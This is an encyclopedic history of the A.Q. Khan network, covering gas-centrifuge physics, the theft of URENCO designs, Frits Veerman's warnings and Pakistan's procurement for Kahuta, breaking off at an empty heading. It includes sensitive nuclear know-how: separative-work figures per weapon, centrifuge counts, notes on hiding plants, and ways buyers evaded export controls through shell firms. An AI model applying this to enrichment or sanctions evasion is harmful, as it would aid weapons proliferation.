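# The A.Q. Khan network and the spread of stolen centrifuge designs

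## Uranium centrifuges and the controls on them before 1975

The A.Q. Khan network was a group of engineers, traders and firms that first bought equipment for Pakistan's uranium enrichment plant and later sold the same technology to other states. Its central figure, Abdul Qadeer Khan, was a Pakistani metallurgist. In the early 1970s he worked in Amsterdam for FDO, an engineering laboratory under contract to the Dutch partner in URENCO, the British, Dutch and German enrichment consortium. He copied secret designs for gas centrifuges, left for Pakistan in 1975, and used them and his European contacts to build the plant at Kahuta that enriched uranium for Pakistan's bomb. He and his partners then sold centrifuge parts, drawings and advice to Iran, North Korea and Libya. The trade collapsed in 2003, when Libya agreed to dismantle its weapons programmes and Pakistan acknowledged that its enrichment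 know-how had reached other states.

### How a centrifuge enriches uranium

The hardest step in making a nuclear weapon is getting the fissile material, the plutonium or uranium whose atoms split in a chain reaction. That difficulty, the starting point of *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008), is why centrifuge drawings were worth stealing. Plutonium is made in nuclear reactors, which are large and hard to hide. Uranium can be mined, but only about 0.7% of it is the fissile isotope uranium-235. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is chemically identical and very slightly heavier. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 to a few per cent for most power reactors and usually to about 90% for weapons. Uranium enriched to 20% or more is called highly enriched uranium (HEU).

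A gas centrifuge does this with a hollow cylinder spinning very fast. Operators feed in uranium hexafluoride gas. The spin presses the gas against the wall, where the heavier molecules collect slightly more than the lighter ones. The effect is small because the masses differ by only about 3 parts in 350, but it grows steeply with the speed of the wall, which is why designers have always wanted faster machines. A slow vertical circulation then turns the small difference between axis and wall into a larger one between top and bottom. One outlet draws off the slightly enriched gas and another the depleted remainder.

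A single centrifuge enriches uranium too little, and handles too little gas (typically milligrams a second), to be of much use. Engineers therefore pipe centrifuges together in a cascade, with machines in series to raise the enrichment and machines in parallel to raise the flow. Natural uranium has one atom of uranium-235 for every 140 or so of uranium-238, while weapons-grade uranium has nine for every one, so the ratio has to rise more than a thousandfold. Wood and colleagues put the number of stages needed at only 30 to 40, even with first-generation centrifuges. Gaseous diffusion, the older method, pumps the gas through porous barriers and needs far more stages because each one separates the isotopes so little.

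### Separative work and the size of a bomb plant

Engineers rate a centrifuge or a plant in separative work units (SWU) per year. The unit comes in kilograms and measures effort, though it is not a measure of energy. It rests on a "value function" due to the physicist Paul Dirac, which gives a number to uranium of any concentration *x*, where *x* is the fraction of uranium-235:

$$V(x) = (2x-1)\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$$

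The function is zero for a half-and-half mixture and climbs towards either pure isotope. Its odd shape follows from one requirement, which Glaser (2008), in *Characteristics of the Gas Centrifuge for Uranium Enrichment and Their Relevance*, sets out: a machine's rating should not depend on the concentration of what passes through it. When a centrifuge splits a stream in two, the difference in concentration between the two parts is proportional to $x(1-x)$. The gain in value is proportional to the square of that difference times the second derivative of *V*. For the concentration to cancel out, the second derivative has to be $1/[x(1-x)]^2$, and integrating twice gives the formula. (There is an older derivation from entropy, by Klaus Fuchs and Rudolf Peierls in 1942. Bernstein (2009), in *SWU for U and Me*, follows it patiently and then admits that he cannot make sense of one of its steps.)

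The work done in turning an amount of feed *F* into an amount of product *P* and an amount of waste *W*, known as tails, is the value that comes out minus the value that went in:

$$\text{SWU} = P\,V(x_P) + W\,V(x_W) - F\,V(x_F)$$

By conservation of mass, producing one kilogram of 90% enriched uranium from natural uranium at 0.711%, with tails at 0.3%, requires about 218.25 kg of feed and leaves 217.25 kg of tails. The value function is 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the tails and 4.869 for the feed, so the work is 1.758 + 217.25 × 5.771 − 218.25 × 4.869, or about 193 separative work units (SWU). Producing 25 kg, a common planning figure for one weapon, takes about 4,800 SWU and five and a half tonnes of natural uranium.

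The separative work needed per kilogram of enriched uranium depends on the assumptions. Bernstein calculates 231 SWU per kilogram for a 95% product with tails at 0.25%, but rounding inflates his figure, and with more decimal places his inputs give about 223. Leaving less uranium-235 in the tails reduces the feed needed but requires more separative work.

Pakistan's first two centrifuge types, the P-1 and the P-2, both derived from designs in the URENCO countries. Producing the roughly 4,800 SWU needed for one bomb in a year would take about 2,400 P-1s at 2 SWU a year each, or about 970 P-2s at 5 SWU. These ratings are at the low end of the published range. Glaser gives 2–3 SWU a year for the P-1 and 5–6 for the P-2, and his model of similar machines yields 2.5 and 6.0, which would reduce the numbers to about 1,900 and 800. He has few measurements to check the model against because of secrecy,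 but the ratings are probably good enough to estimate how many bombs' worth a plant could produce per year.

The machine counts are also minimums because they are based on a well-designed cascade in which nothing breaks. Wood and colleagues estimate that a plant of 5,904 P-1 machines arranged to make reactor fuel could produce about 40 kg of weapons-grade uranium in a year from natural feed if its operators simply passed the product through again. The formula alone, at 2.5 SWU a machine, would give about 76 kg.

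### Quick to convert and easy to hide

Most of the work of enriching uranium to 90% goes into the first few per cent. Bernstein's figure of 231 SWU per kilogram falls to about 73 if the feed is already reactor fuel. A country with a civilian plant and a stock of its product has therefore done much of the work before it breaks any rule. A centrifuge also holds only a few grams of gas, so a cascade settles quickly after a change of feed. Wood and colleagues estimate that a plant built for fuel could begin producing weapons material within days, and that one sized to supply a single commercial reactor has enough capacity for dozens of weapons a year.

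Alternatively, the country could build a second plant in secret. A typical centrifuge plant draws about 160 watts per square metre, which Wood and colleagues compare to a food-service building, while a gaseous-diffusion plant draws about 10,000. Most of the pipework runs below atmospheric pressure, so a leak lets air in and very little uranium out. The uranium that escapes is undetectable beyond a few kilometres, so an inspector would already need to know roughly where to look.

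### Early attempts at secrecy

American physicists made the first serious attempt at a uranium centrifuge. The Manhattan Project, the wartime US bomb programme, backed the work of Jesse Beams at the University of Virginia but dropped it in 1944 because his machines kept breaking down. The working design came from the Soviet Union, where captive German and Austrian scientists spent much of the following decade on the problem. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian, led the experiments. *Zippe's Centrifuges* (Wellerstein, 2012), which draws on research by R. Scott Kemp, describes the improvements as clever engineering with no special materials and no real "secret". Kemp supports this by arguing that the component ideas were older than the Manhattan Project. If this description is right, other competent engineers could always have found the same solutions.

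The Soviets released Zippe in 1956. They did not let him take any plans, but he told Bernstein he had them in his head. The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the American nuclear programme, brought him to Washington for a briefing in early 1957, and from 1958 he rebuilt the machine at Beams's university. The work was unclassified. Half a century later, Wellerstein found the progress reports, with diagrams and photographs, on a public US Department of Energy website.

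The United States had already tried once to keep centrifuges from another country. In 1954 Brazil asked to buy three low-capacity machines from a firm in occupied West Germany, and the occupation authorities refused at American urging. Brazil got its centrifuges a few years later, once West Germany could decide for itself. Burr (2015), a historian who published the declassified papers on the episode, found no record of exactly why the State Department objected.

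In February 1960, analysts at Union Carbide, an Atomic Energy Commission contractor, reported that "it would not be too difficult" to build a small clandestine plant making enough enriched uranium for a few weapons. They sorted countries into three classes by level of industry and estimated how long each would need. A second Union Carbide study revised the estimates in 1964, after a company team of no more than 15 people had built and run a small cascade within 15 months. Both sets of estimates appear in the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012), a collection of declassified documents.

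| Class of country | Examples | 1960 estimate | 1964 estimate, without US knowledge | 1964 estimate, with US knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X: highly industrial | Sweden, West Germany | 5 years | 8 years | 5 years |
| Y: intermediate | Brazil, Israel | 6.5 years | about 9 years | about 7 years |
| Z: little industry | Egypt; Pakistan (1964) | 8 years, with help from a class X country | could not do it | about 9 years, with foreign advisers and imported equipment |

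The 1964 figures are in effect estimates of how much a leak of American work would help other countries. Knowledge of that work would save Sweden three years and Brazil two. The analysts placed Pakistan in the lowest class and judged that it could build a plant only with outside knowledge, advisers and equipment. The censors cut most of the reasoning from the released study, so it is hard to say how reliable the exact numbers are.

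The AEC responded by trying to make centrifuge research secret. It could easily classify its own work, but the West Germans and the Dutch were working in the open, and AEC staff considered the West German programme the most complete in the world. In July 1960 an American team went to Bonn, The Hague and London to ask for classification. Arthur Hartman, a State Department official, had predicted that secrecy would look like a cover for a German bomb and that German industry would suspect a plot to protect America's fuel monopoly. The Germans did worry about appearances, but they agreed, to the Americans' surprise.

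British officials objected that enough was already in print for a country to probably be able to build inefficient centrifuges and make HEU anyway. Jacob Kistemaker, who led the Dutch work, gave a partial answer. He said the Germans had published a good deal of theory but had held back the practical know-how, which might be the part worth guarding.

The talks leaked to a trade newsletter within weeks, and by October 1960 the "cheap" atomic bomb was on the front pages of the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*. West Germany still announced that it would classify the work, and the Netherlands followed in early 1961. Burr calls the result an unwritten "gentlemen's agreement". John McCone, the AEC chairman, had told Congress that controlling the secret might be almost impossible but that "it is worth trying".

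Wellerstein thinks the Americans restricted their own scientists while Europeans carried on more freely. Burr's documents suggest that this was true for only a year or so. However, the agreement covered new developments and could not withdraw information already released. An AEC task force conceded in about January 1967 that a country might still make significant progress from unclassified information alone. A chemist at Oak Ridge, the US enrichment laboratory, had already judged in 1961 that the chances of finding a deliberately hidden centrifuge plant were "very poor".

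### Almelo, safeguards and the first supplier lists

The European governments wanted centrifuges for commercial reasons. Nuclear power was growing, the United States had a near-monopoly on enriched uranium, and with centrifuges they could enrich their own. On 4 March 1970 Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands signed a treaty at Almelo, in the eastern Netherlands, to develop the process together. In 1971 their industrial partners founded URENCO to sell enrichment services, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International.

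Under the treaty, published by Her Majesty's Stationery Office as *Agreement on Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge* (1971), a Joint Committee of the three governments had to approve unanimously any transfer of information, licences or equipment outside their territories. The governments undertook that nothing from the project would help a state without nuclear weapons to get them. Visitors to restricted areas needed written accreditation, sent in advance by their own government's security agency. Each government ran day-to-day security on its own territory, to agreed minimum standards. If a secret got out, the state where it happened had to inform its partners, but it alone could investigate and prosecute. The Dutch government was therefore responsible, in practice, for the security of a contractor in Amsterdam.

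The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) came into force the day after the signing at Almelo. Under it, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections, in return for help with civilian nuclear technology and a promise of eventual disarmament by the states that had them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna was responsible for the inspections, and its system of checks is called safeguards. Safeguards are meant to detect a diversion of nuclear material early enough for other governments to react, but they do not physically prevent one. Timely detection is harder when a centrifuge plant is quickly converted or well hidden. Pakistan and India stayed outside the treaty.

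Article III.2 of the NPT forbids members to supply nuclear material, or equipment "especially designed or prepared" for processing, using or producing fissile material, to any state without nuclear weapons unless the material involved is under safeguards. The treaty does not define the quoted phrase, so fifteen supplier states met in Vienna between 1971 and 1974, under the Swiss professor Claude Zangger, to agree on what it covered. Their list, published in September 1974, is called a "trigger list" because exporting anything on it triggers a demand for safeguards (Zangger Committee, 2026). A buyer outside the NPT also had to promise not to divert the material to explosives, and not to re-export listed goods unless the next recipient accepted safeguards too.

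The list was not legally binding, and each member applied it through its own export law. It was also short, partly by design. According to NonPro Archive's *Pages 22-28 from FCO 96991* (2023), which describes a British government file, Britain worked to keep the list as short as possible and to confine it to readily identifiable items. The Committee added a few specific pieces of isotope-separation equipment only in December 1978, and detail on gas centrifuges only in February 1984.

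India's nuclear test of May 1974, which used technology that Canada and the United States had supplied for peaceful purposes, persuaded the main exporters that they needed firmer export controls. They also needed the cooperation of France, a major supplier that had not joined the NPT. They formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, at first known as the London Club; NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group* dates its first meeting to November 1975. French participation made the group possible, but National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014) indicates that it also pushed the guidelines towards the least that all members would accept. The group adopted the Zangger Committee's list of controlled goods, as Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Why was the NSG created?* explains. That list covered complete enrichment plants, but generally not the vacuum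 pumps, machine tools or high-strength aluminium that any customer could order.

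## How designs left URENCO's contractors in the Netherlands and Germany

The supplier lists of the 1970s applied to goods that crossed a border. They did not restrict what an engineer could read at work, and Khan's employer, FDO, gave him access to many documents.

### Khan at FDO

Khan joined the FDO laboratory in May 1972, according to *Atoomspion Khan stal veel geavanceerdere Nederlandse nucleaire technologie dan tot nu toe* (2005), a statement by the Dutch radio programme VPRO Argos, which had obtained a secret government report on him. He had a metallurgy degree from Delft, and FDO assigned him to research metals for the centrifuge project of Ultra-Centrifuge Nederland (UCN), the Dutch partner in URENCO.

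Under the security rules attached to the Treaty of Almelo, he should not have been near it. Nationals of a fourth country could see confidential information only if the three governments' Joint Committee expressly agreed, and nobody asked the committee about Khan. Hansard (1979), the record of the British parliament, has Norman Lamont, a junior energy minister, explaining this to the House of Commons shortly before six on a December morning. Khan did hold some sort of clearance. Shepherd (1979), in *Pages 6-7 from FCO 96952*, a letter in a British Foreign Office file, passes on a complaint from one Kruyt that it rested on Khan's stated intention to apply for Dutch citizenship, which he never carried out. (Kruyt also thought that Khan could have done little damage.)

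Khan, a contractor's metallurgist, was probably brought into the Almelo plant because UCN wanted German design papers translated quickly, and he could read them and understood the engineering. This is an inference, because Lamont said that Khan went there for a short period as a translator but did not say which papers he translated. Nuclear Engineering International dates his work there to 1974. A veteran of the programme told the magazine that Khan saw a wealth of data on the G-2, a German centrifuge, because UCN was "in a hurry" to set that machine up in the Netherlands. Tam Dalyell, the Labour MP who had called the debate, asked whether the plant had let Khan in for 10 days simply because he was supposed to know something about hydrogen corrosion. Lamont did not answer, so the 10-day figure comes only from Dalyell's question.

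The arrangements at FDO may have done more harm. In a July 1979 report quoted by Argos, a Dutch investigating group found that FDO had needed English translations of some reports on the manufacture of certain parts. Khan offered, unprompted, to have his wife translate them, and he took them home. The reports were classified up to "confidential". FDO's head of personnel, who was also its security inspector, later listed the reports that Mr or Mrs Khan had translated. The Dutch internal security service, the BVD, tried to interview Mrs Khan in 1979, but its minutes record that she had already left (BVD, 1979). The investigating group concluded that Khan could have gathered all of FDO's centrifuge knowledge.

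Khan left for Pakistan in December 1975, but FDO kept him as an employee until March 1976, apparently believing he was on holiday. FDO's former lawyer recalled that investigators later looked into parts the company had sent to Pakistan at Khan's request during this "holiday", according to *Onderzoek benadeling Veerman* (2021), a Dutch interior ministry memo about the colleague who reported Khan.

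### Frits Veerman's warnings

Frits Veerman was FDO's technical photographer, and for a time he took Khan with him everywhere. In mid-1975 Khan asked him to photograph centrifuge drawings at Khan's house. The request is the best evidence that Khan had drawings at home as well as the reports for translation. On a visit there in mid-1976, Veerman gathered that the people he spoke to hoped to get information from him about the centrifuge project. He also said he had been offered a free ticket to Pakistan more than once.

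According to the ministry's memo, Veerman telephoned FDO's parent company, the engineering group VMF-Stork, in 1975 and told a director's secretary, without giving his name, that he suspected a foreign colleague. Nothing seemed to happen, so he rang again. In 1976, in a car with his manager, he said he was surprised that a foreign colleague was seeing material that he himself had needed vetting to see. He kept it vague because he knew that Khan and the manager got on well. He first described his suspicions in detail in September 1976, once it was clear that Khan was not coming back, at a meeting with the parent company's directors and a BVD officer.

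Veerman said at a 2020 hearing that he had waited because the managers had been students with Khan and he expected them to cover for one another, according to the record attached to *Beslissing op klacht*, the Ministerie van BZK's decision on his complaint. In 1980, however, he had told the police that he informed his superiors while Khan was still at FDO. The Dutch government's 1979 report and a later inquiry by a public body, the House for Whistleblowers, both date his warning to September 1976.

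By that date the designs had been gone for nine months. Only the anonymous telephone calls could have come early enough to prevent the theft, and the ministry could not establish whether Veerman named Khan in them. Dirk van Delft, whose book on the affair the memo quotes, doubts that the Netherlands could have stopped Khan by taking Veerman seriously, but thinks that better intelligence work by the BVD might have stopped him. That seems fair about the theft, but it does not excuse what followed, because Khan came back to the Netherlands several times even though the BVD had a named suspect from September 1976.

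### The dismissal and the inquiries into it

In the summer of 1977 Veerman showed FDO's management a letter in which Khan asked him for photographs of classified items. According to a BVD report of 1979, a director asked for the letter several times, said it would be dangerous for FDO if the police got hold of it, and suggested burning it. Veerman refused to hand it over. That October FDO applied for a permit to dismiss him, on the grounds that technical progress and a weak economy had left too little work. It got the permit in March 1978, and his job ended on 1 July. He found work at a social insurance office in Hilversum, where the BVD came to see him again the following summer.

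Two official bodies have since disagreed about why FDO dismissed Veerman. The National Ombudsman, reporting in October 1986 on Veerman's complaint against the BVD, thought it plausible that FDO's stated grounds were the real ones. He found that the dismissal had no connection, or at least no direct one, with what Veerman had told the BVD. He also thought it unlikely that the BVD had threatened Veerman with prosecution if he talked. Ministerie van BZK's *Brief van de Minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2006) sets out these findings. In this letter, the minister also had to correct his statement to parliament two weeks earlier that a court had examined the case and found nothing amiss.

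The House for Whistleblowers came to the opposite view in July 2020. In *genoegdoening voor atoomklokkenluider Frits Veerman*, an exchange between an MP and the interior minister, Van Raak and Ollongren (2020) give its finding that Veerman's report probably caused both a change in his duties and his dismissal. The views differ partly because the Ombudsman was judging the security service, while the House could examine only the employer. Still, they contradict each other on whether FDO gave its true reason. The House's finding is probably the better one, since it heard witnesses the Ombudsman had not, as Veerman's side pointed out in 2020.

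Veerman also wanted redress from the state. He said that the BVD and the police had questioned him about 30 times, that they had searched his home, and that officials had pressed him to keep quiet during a day-long session before an examining magistrate in 1983. He died in February 2021, before the ministry finished looking into his claims. Its officials found records of three BVD interviews, one in 1976 and two in 1979, and a police report that mentions three or four visits. They found nothing to show intimidation, but the police day reports for Laren, the town where he had lived, are missing for 1975 to 1985, and the criminal file on Khan has disappeared. Veerman's memory had also become unreliable, and his son told van Delft that he could exaggerate. This weakens his account of the harassment more than his account of Khan, which Khan's letters and a BVD note of September 1976 support.

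The minister, Kajsa Ollongren, closed the matter in January 2022. Ministerie van BZK's *Brief van de Minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2022) expresses deep regret that Veerman had waited so long for recognition and says that he had done his civic duty. It offers no compensation because it could not be established that government conduct had harmed him. The letter relies on the Ombudsman to clear the state of any part in the dismissal and adds that the House's report does not change this. However, the report does affect the Ombudsman's reasoning, because he cleared the BVD partly on the basis of FDO's explanation, which the House has since rejected. This does not show that the BVD was behind the dismissal, and no document found so far suggests that it was.

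### What the Dutch government told parliament

Britain asked for a full report in April 1979, when stories about Khan were appearing in the press. The Dutch gave the Joint Committee interim findings that June, two years and nine months after a BVD officer had listened to Veerman's account. The treaty required the Dutch to report a breach, and in December Lamont still had no satisfactory explanation of why they had not. Dalyell guessed that they were embarrassed, because nuclear policy could bring down a Dutch government and nobody wanted to admit that the Netherlands, of all countries, had helped to spread the bomb.

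An interdepartmental working group finished the main report, known as the Bos report, on 4 October 1979. Parliament discussed only an adapted version, according to the city archive project that hosts the Bos working group's *Investigative report Kahn-affair (1979)* (2005). The government sent parliament that version on 29 February 1980, according to Hansard (1980). According to the adapted version, the working group had not been able to establish conclusively that Khan had deliberately taken secret data or passed them to a foreign power, but it was plausible that Pakistan had obtained sensitive knowledge through him and had saved considerable time. Kernenergie in Nederland's *Kamer krijgt zeer gekuiste versie van Khan-rapport*, a page on a site critical of the nuclear industry, quotes this wording. It also records a URENCO spokesman's remark in 1998 that, as far as the company knew, Khan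 had never obtained any information.

The 1980 public version left out the 4-M, the most modern Dutch centrifuge in 1979. Argos reported the omission on 14 January 2005, using a copy of the secret July 1979 report. In 2004 the foreign minister, Ben Bot, had told parliament that there was nothing to add to the 1980 account. The government published the main text of the 1979 report in November 2005, with names blacked out and with the Ministerie van Economische Zaken's *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2005) as the cover letter. It published the annexes in December.

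### Which designs he took

The evidence differs a good deal from one item to the next.

| Item | What the record supports | What is inferred |
|---|---|---|
| CNOR and SNOR (Dutch) | The Dutch investigation concluded that Pakistan had obtained and copied the design | That Khan carried the drawings himself |
| G-2 (German) | A programme veteran says that Khan had wide access to its data; Western intelligence judged before 1992 that Pakistan had built it | Which papers he copied, and where |
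| 4-M (Dutch) | FDO's own list of his assignments includes 4-M work, with translation of reports from 1975 | That he saw or took the drawings |
| Supplier list | His work brought him into contact with outside firms | That he left with a list |

The first two rows come from Nuclear Engineering International, which also rates the machines whose design papers Khan saw in 1974 at 2 to 5 SWU a year. That range fits the usual ratings of Pakistan's P-1 and P-2.

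Khan's access to the 4-M design is contested, because Dutch governments had always maintained that he got away with outdated technology. The investigators of July 1979 wrote that he "can" have seen its drawings. Argos, citing the annexes, calls it certain that he did. The annexes show that he studied metals for the 4-M, did research for its drive and tested joints in the cascade piping. He also often visited a firm close to FDO that made motor parts for it. But the annexes that Argos quotes do not establish that he saw the drawings, which are distinct from reports on how to manufacture parts. Perhaps that matters less than it seems, since manufacturing reports contain the practical know-how that, according to Kistemaker, the Germans had kept out of print.

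Sources disagree on whether the P-1 was based on a German or a Dutch design. In February 2004 the IAEA wrote that Libya's L-1 was an old European design "also referred to as G-1, or P-1". The G-1 was a simple early German model. People close to the URENCO programme told Nuclear Engineering International much the same about the P-1. Stop Wapenhandel's *Dutch government withholds crucial information* (2005), a press release by a Dutch campaign against the arms trade, summarises a January 2005 report in the trade newsletter Nuclear Fuel that disputed this. A senior official involved in both the Iranian and the Libyan investigations told the newsletter that neither programme had any connection with the G-1 and that the "finger prints" were Dutch. Some details of the P-1, such as the number of segments in its rotor, resembled the 4-M.

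The P-1 is more likely Dutch than German, because an official who had worked on both cases is probably more reliable than a footnote. It is harder to say whether the P-1 descends from the 4-M, since CNOR and SNOR came out of the same Dutch programme and signs of Dutch origin would fit them too. Stop Wapenhandel itself asked whether Khan had seen the 4-M papers in person or somebody else had leaked them.

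Dalyell thought that knowing where to buy parts was possibly the most important thing Khan took home. The Dutch government evidently still considered such knowledge valuable thirty years later, when Brinkhorst (2005) explained in *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* that company names in the annexes had been blacked out partly because the identity of those who make or supply certain components is sensitive. None of this shows that Khan took a list of suppliers with him, and he may not have needed one. Henk Slebos, a friend from his student days who became one of his main suppliers, already appears in the annexes as a visitor in connection with the piping work.

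### The leak from MAN Technologie to Iraq

URENCO's German partner, Uranit, lost designs too. In the 1980s, at least two experts from MAN Technologie, a German firm working in partnership with URENCO, helped Iraq try to build centrifuges. Nuclear Engineering International reports that they supplied blueprints and know-how for G-1 type machines and a nearly complete set of blueprints for the TC-11, an advanced carbon-fibre centrifuge. Inspectors later found drawings in Iraq with Uranit's proprietary markings. The IAEA also concluded that Iraqi spies had penetrated a second German firm, Interatom, and might have obtained information on cascade design there.

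Iraq planned to have a cascade of 500 G-1 type machines running by 1996. Western officials associated the G-1 with an output of 1 to 2 SWU a year, and at that rate the cascade would have taken five to ten years to do the separative work for one bomb. It was a step towards a larger plant, but the 1991 Gulf War interrupted the work before Iraq could complete the cascade.

In both cases the designs left through a contractor. Khan never worked for URENCO directly, and an inquiry in the 1990s found no evidence that any of URENCO's own staff had helped Iraq. The existing rule on foreign nationals would have kept Khan out if anyone had applied it, but it could not have stopped German experts at a German partner firm, who had legitimate reasons to handle the drawings.

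Their motives are harder to compare. Khan took the designs to his own country's bomb programme, although it is uncertain when he decided to do so. Dalyell believed that Khan came to Europe as a genuine researcher and that someone persuaded him in the mid-1970s. The public account of the leak from MAN gives no evidence for or against money as the experts' motive, though it is the obvious guess because they had no such tie to Iraq.

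A colleague became suspicious of Khan within about three years of his arrival, but the warning led to no effective action. Nobody inside MAN seems to have raised the alarm. Iraq's purchases in Europe made intelligence analysts suspicious during the 1980s, but inspectors uncovered the full extent of its nuclear programme only after the 1991 Gulf War, when the UN Security Council gave them the power to search. Without the war, the MAN leak might have stayed hidden much longer.

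### What URENCO changed

After the Khan affair, the Dutch government looked for weak points in its centrifuge programme and made some adjustments. URENCO reviewed its procedures in 1979 at the request of the Joint Committee, which considered the results that September and found the existing rules adequate in principle. The committee asked security experts to study detailed improvements, strengthened the monitoring of how each country applied the rules, and arranged for regular reports from the three national security authorities. This was a reasonable response to the failure, since the Dutch had ignored an existing rule, but contractors kept much the same access as before.

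URENCO did not address the risk from contractors until the early 1990s, about twenty years after FDO hired Khan, when Germany had a similar case. A full-scale security inquiry led the company to tighten its internal controls on technology considerably and to severely restrict what third parties, especially consultants and contract organisations, could see. In 2004, as centrifuges derived from URENCO designs were turning up in Iran and Libya, the Dutch government said that security in the programme still needed adjusting, particularly on the "need to know".

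## Pakistan buys the parts for its enrichment plant at Kahuta

Khan returned to Pakistan in December 1975 knowing a good deal about how to build a centrifuge, but Pakistan had no industry that could make one. He later called it a country that "could not make sewing needles, good bicycles or even ordinary durable metalled roads". His solution was to buy everything he needed on the open market (Clary, 2004, *Dr. Khan's Nuclear WalMart*). After a short time under the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission, Khan moved to a separate organisation, the Engineering Research Laboratories, to set up the plant at Kahuta. President Zia ul-Haq later renamed the organisation Khan Research Laboratories (KRL).

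Khan needed special steel, vacuum valves, electrical equipment, lathes and much else. European firms were keen to sell, and Khan recalled that they "literally begged us to buy their equipment". Thirty years later, the programme still depended on foreign spare parts, materials and instruments, according to *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts* (Albright and Hinderstein, 2006).

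### Buying a centrifuge in pieces

Many of the early purchases were legal, because export lists covered the finished machine and Pakistan was buying parts. In 1979, for example, a Swiss official named von Arx told British diplomats that his government had no legal basis for stopping the Swiss firm VAT from selling vacuum valves to Pakistan, according to *Page 18 from FCO 96949* (2023), a summary of a Foreign Office telegram. Swiss regulations followed the suppliers' trigger list and covered gas centrifuge assemblies but not their components.

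Pakistani officials placed many of the orders themselves through the country's embassies and a purchasing arm called the Special Works Organisation. Scientists and military officers posted abroad as diplomats helped Khan buy from hundreds of companies in at least twenty countries, according to The Nation's *Pakistan's Bomb*. The article draws on letters that Khan wrote in 1978 and 1979 to Aziz Abdul Khan, a Pakistani engineer in Canada. In June 1978 a Colonel Majeed had just returned from Japan, and by August he was leaving for Germany, England and Switzerland to look for cable. A German team came to Pakistan for five days.

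When a seller or customs officer might ask questions, the buyers named a harmless customer or bought through another company. In 1981 the Dutch electronics company Philips sold equipment worth 800,000 guilders to OPAK Intertrade, a Swiss firm that was little more than a post-box. OPAK sold it on to PAK Chemical in Islamabad, a cover name for Khan's project. That August the tax adviser who had set up OPAK created another shell company, in London, as the new destination on paper, while the money still went through Zurich. *Project Butter Factory* (Slijper, 2007) reconstructs this deal and takes its title from the code name that Henk Slebos, the man behind OPAK, gave his business with Pakistan.

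### The traders

Slebos met Khan in the 1960s at the technical university in Delft, where both studied metallurgy. They lived in the same town and travelled to the university together every day. Slebos repaired ships for the Dutch navy and in 1974 became commercial director of Explosive Metal Working Holland, a subcontractor to UCN. His boss, Nico Zondag, said he fired Slebos in 1976 after UCN had complained three times about Slebos's curiosity. Late that year Slebos flew to Pakistan. He later told a Dutch court that Khan had asked him early in 1977 to supply a laboratory for enriching reactor fuel, and that he had supplied Khan regularly ever since.

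Gotthard Lerch and Friedrich Tinner came from the vacuum industry, which a centrifuge plant relies on heavily. Lerch, a German, worked in the 1970s and early 1980s for Leybold-Heraeus, a vacuum equipment maker that became a major supplier to several secret nuclear programmes, according to Albright and Hinderstein's *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks*. Tinner, who was Swiss, was chief buyer at VAT, according to a Swiss newspaper report quoted by The Jerusalem Post. Both men probably got to know Khan through their employers' sales to Pakistan.

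Slijper links Peter Griffin, a British trader, to Khan from 1980 and to a Dubai company connected with Slebos and OPAK. Griffin objected to the word "network" because the traders were competing. He said he would sometimes send Pakistan a quotation, hear that the buyers had decided not to go ahead, and later find that someone had passed his price to Slebos, who had undercut him by about 5 per cent. If so, Khan had several suppliers for the same goods, so he could play them off against one another, and the loss of one trader would not stop the plant.

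Khan's former employer, FDO, was another supplier. Its sales manager visited Pakistan in 1976, 1977 and 1979 on trips that Khan arranged, and briefed the BVD after each one. In 1979 FDO had Pakistani orders for vacuum and measuring equipment worth 1.3 million guilders. The Dutch government later opened a criminal investigation into the firm, but the case failed. UPI (1981) reported that investigators suspected nine consignments, at least one of them sent without the required licence.

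### Steel tubes from Tilburg

The largest known Dutch export to the project was hard steel tubes from Van Doorne Transmissie in Tilburg, a firm that the former owners of the DAF vehicle business had kept. Van Doorne received the order through the Pakistani embassy in Bonn and shipped 6,200 tubes between November 1976 and September 1979, when customs at Schiphol airport stopped another 300. Those 300 tubes probably explain why some sources give 6,200 and others 6,500. The Dutch government used the higher figure in its February 1980 report, without naming the firm. A law student in Tilburg then identified Van Doorne in the university newspaper and gave the lower figure, according to *The Khan Affair* (1980), a cable from the US Embassy in The Hague to Washington.

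Dutch law did not generally require a licence to export steel tubing. An economics ministry official told the embassy that traders should still recognise a possible nuclear use and apply for a licence. A ministry spokesman said that Van Doorne had carried on despite oral and written warnings. The firm's manager replied that it had done everything openly and that anyone could order such tubes anywhere. But Slijper quotes evidence that the management was convinced the tubes "would be used for the ultracentrifuge process".

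The authorities were warned in April 1977, when Zondag told a UCN security officer, with a BVD agent and a ministry official present, that Slebos had brought him a metal tube to treat and said it was for ultracentrifuges. Slebos had also shown him drawings. The BVD decided not to investigate further. Zondag also recalled warning UCN's security staff that Slebos was about to take a suitcase of drawings to Pakistan, and being asked why he did not go along and grab it. Slebos found a French firm, Calorstat, to treat the tubes instead. Calorstat also worked for UCN, and two UCN employees discovered the tubes there by accident in February 1979, more than two years after deliveries began.

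In 1984 a court acquitted Van Doorne because the prosecution could not prove that the tubes had been specifically developed for centrifuges. It was not enough that Pakistan might use them in centrifuges. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's phrase "especially designed or prepared" has the same weakness, since a manufacturer can know what a part is for and still argue that it is ordinary.

The customs service received a reprimand for negligence and began to look more closely at dual-use goods. The government also prepared a new list of nuclear items, with an added entry for printed matter and other documents on listed technology, according to Hansard's *HC Deb 05 June 1980 vol 985 c782W* (1980). Khan had left four and a half years earlier.

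### Inverters from Britain

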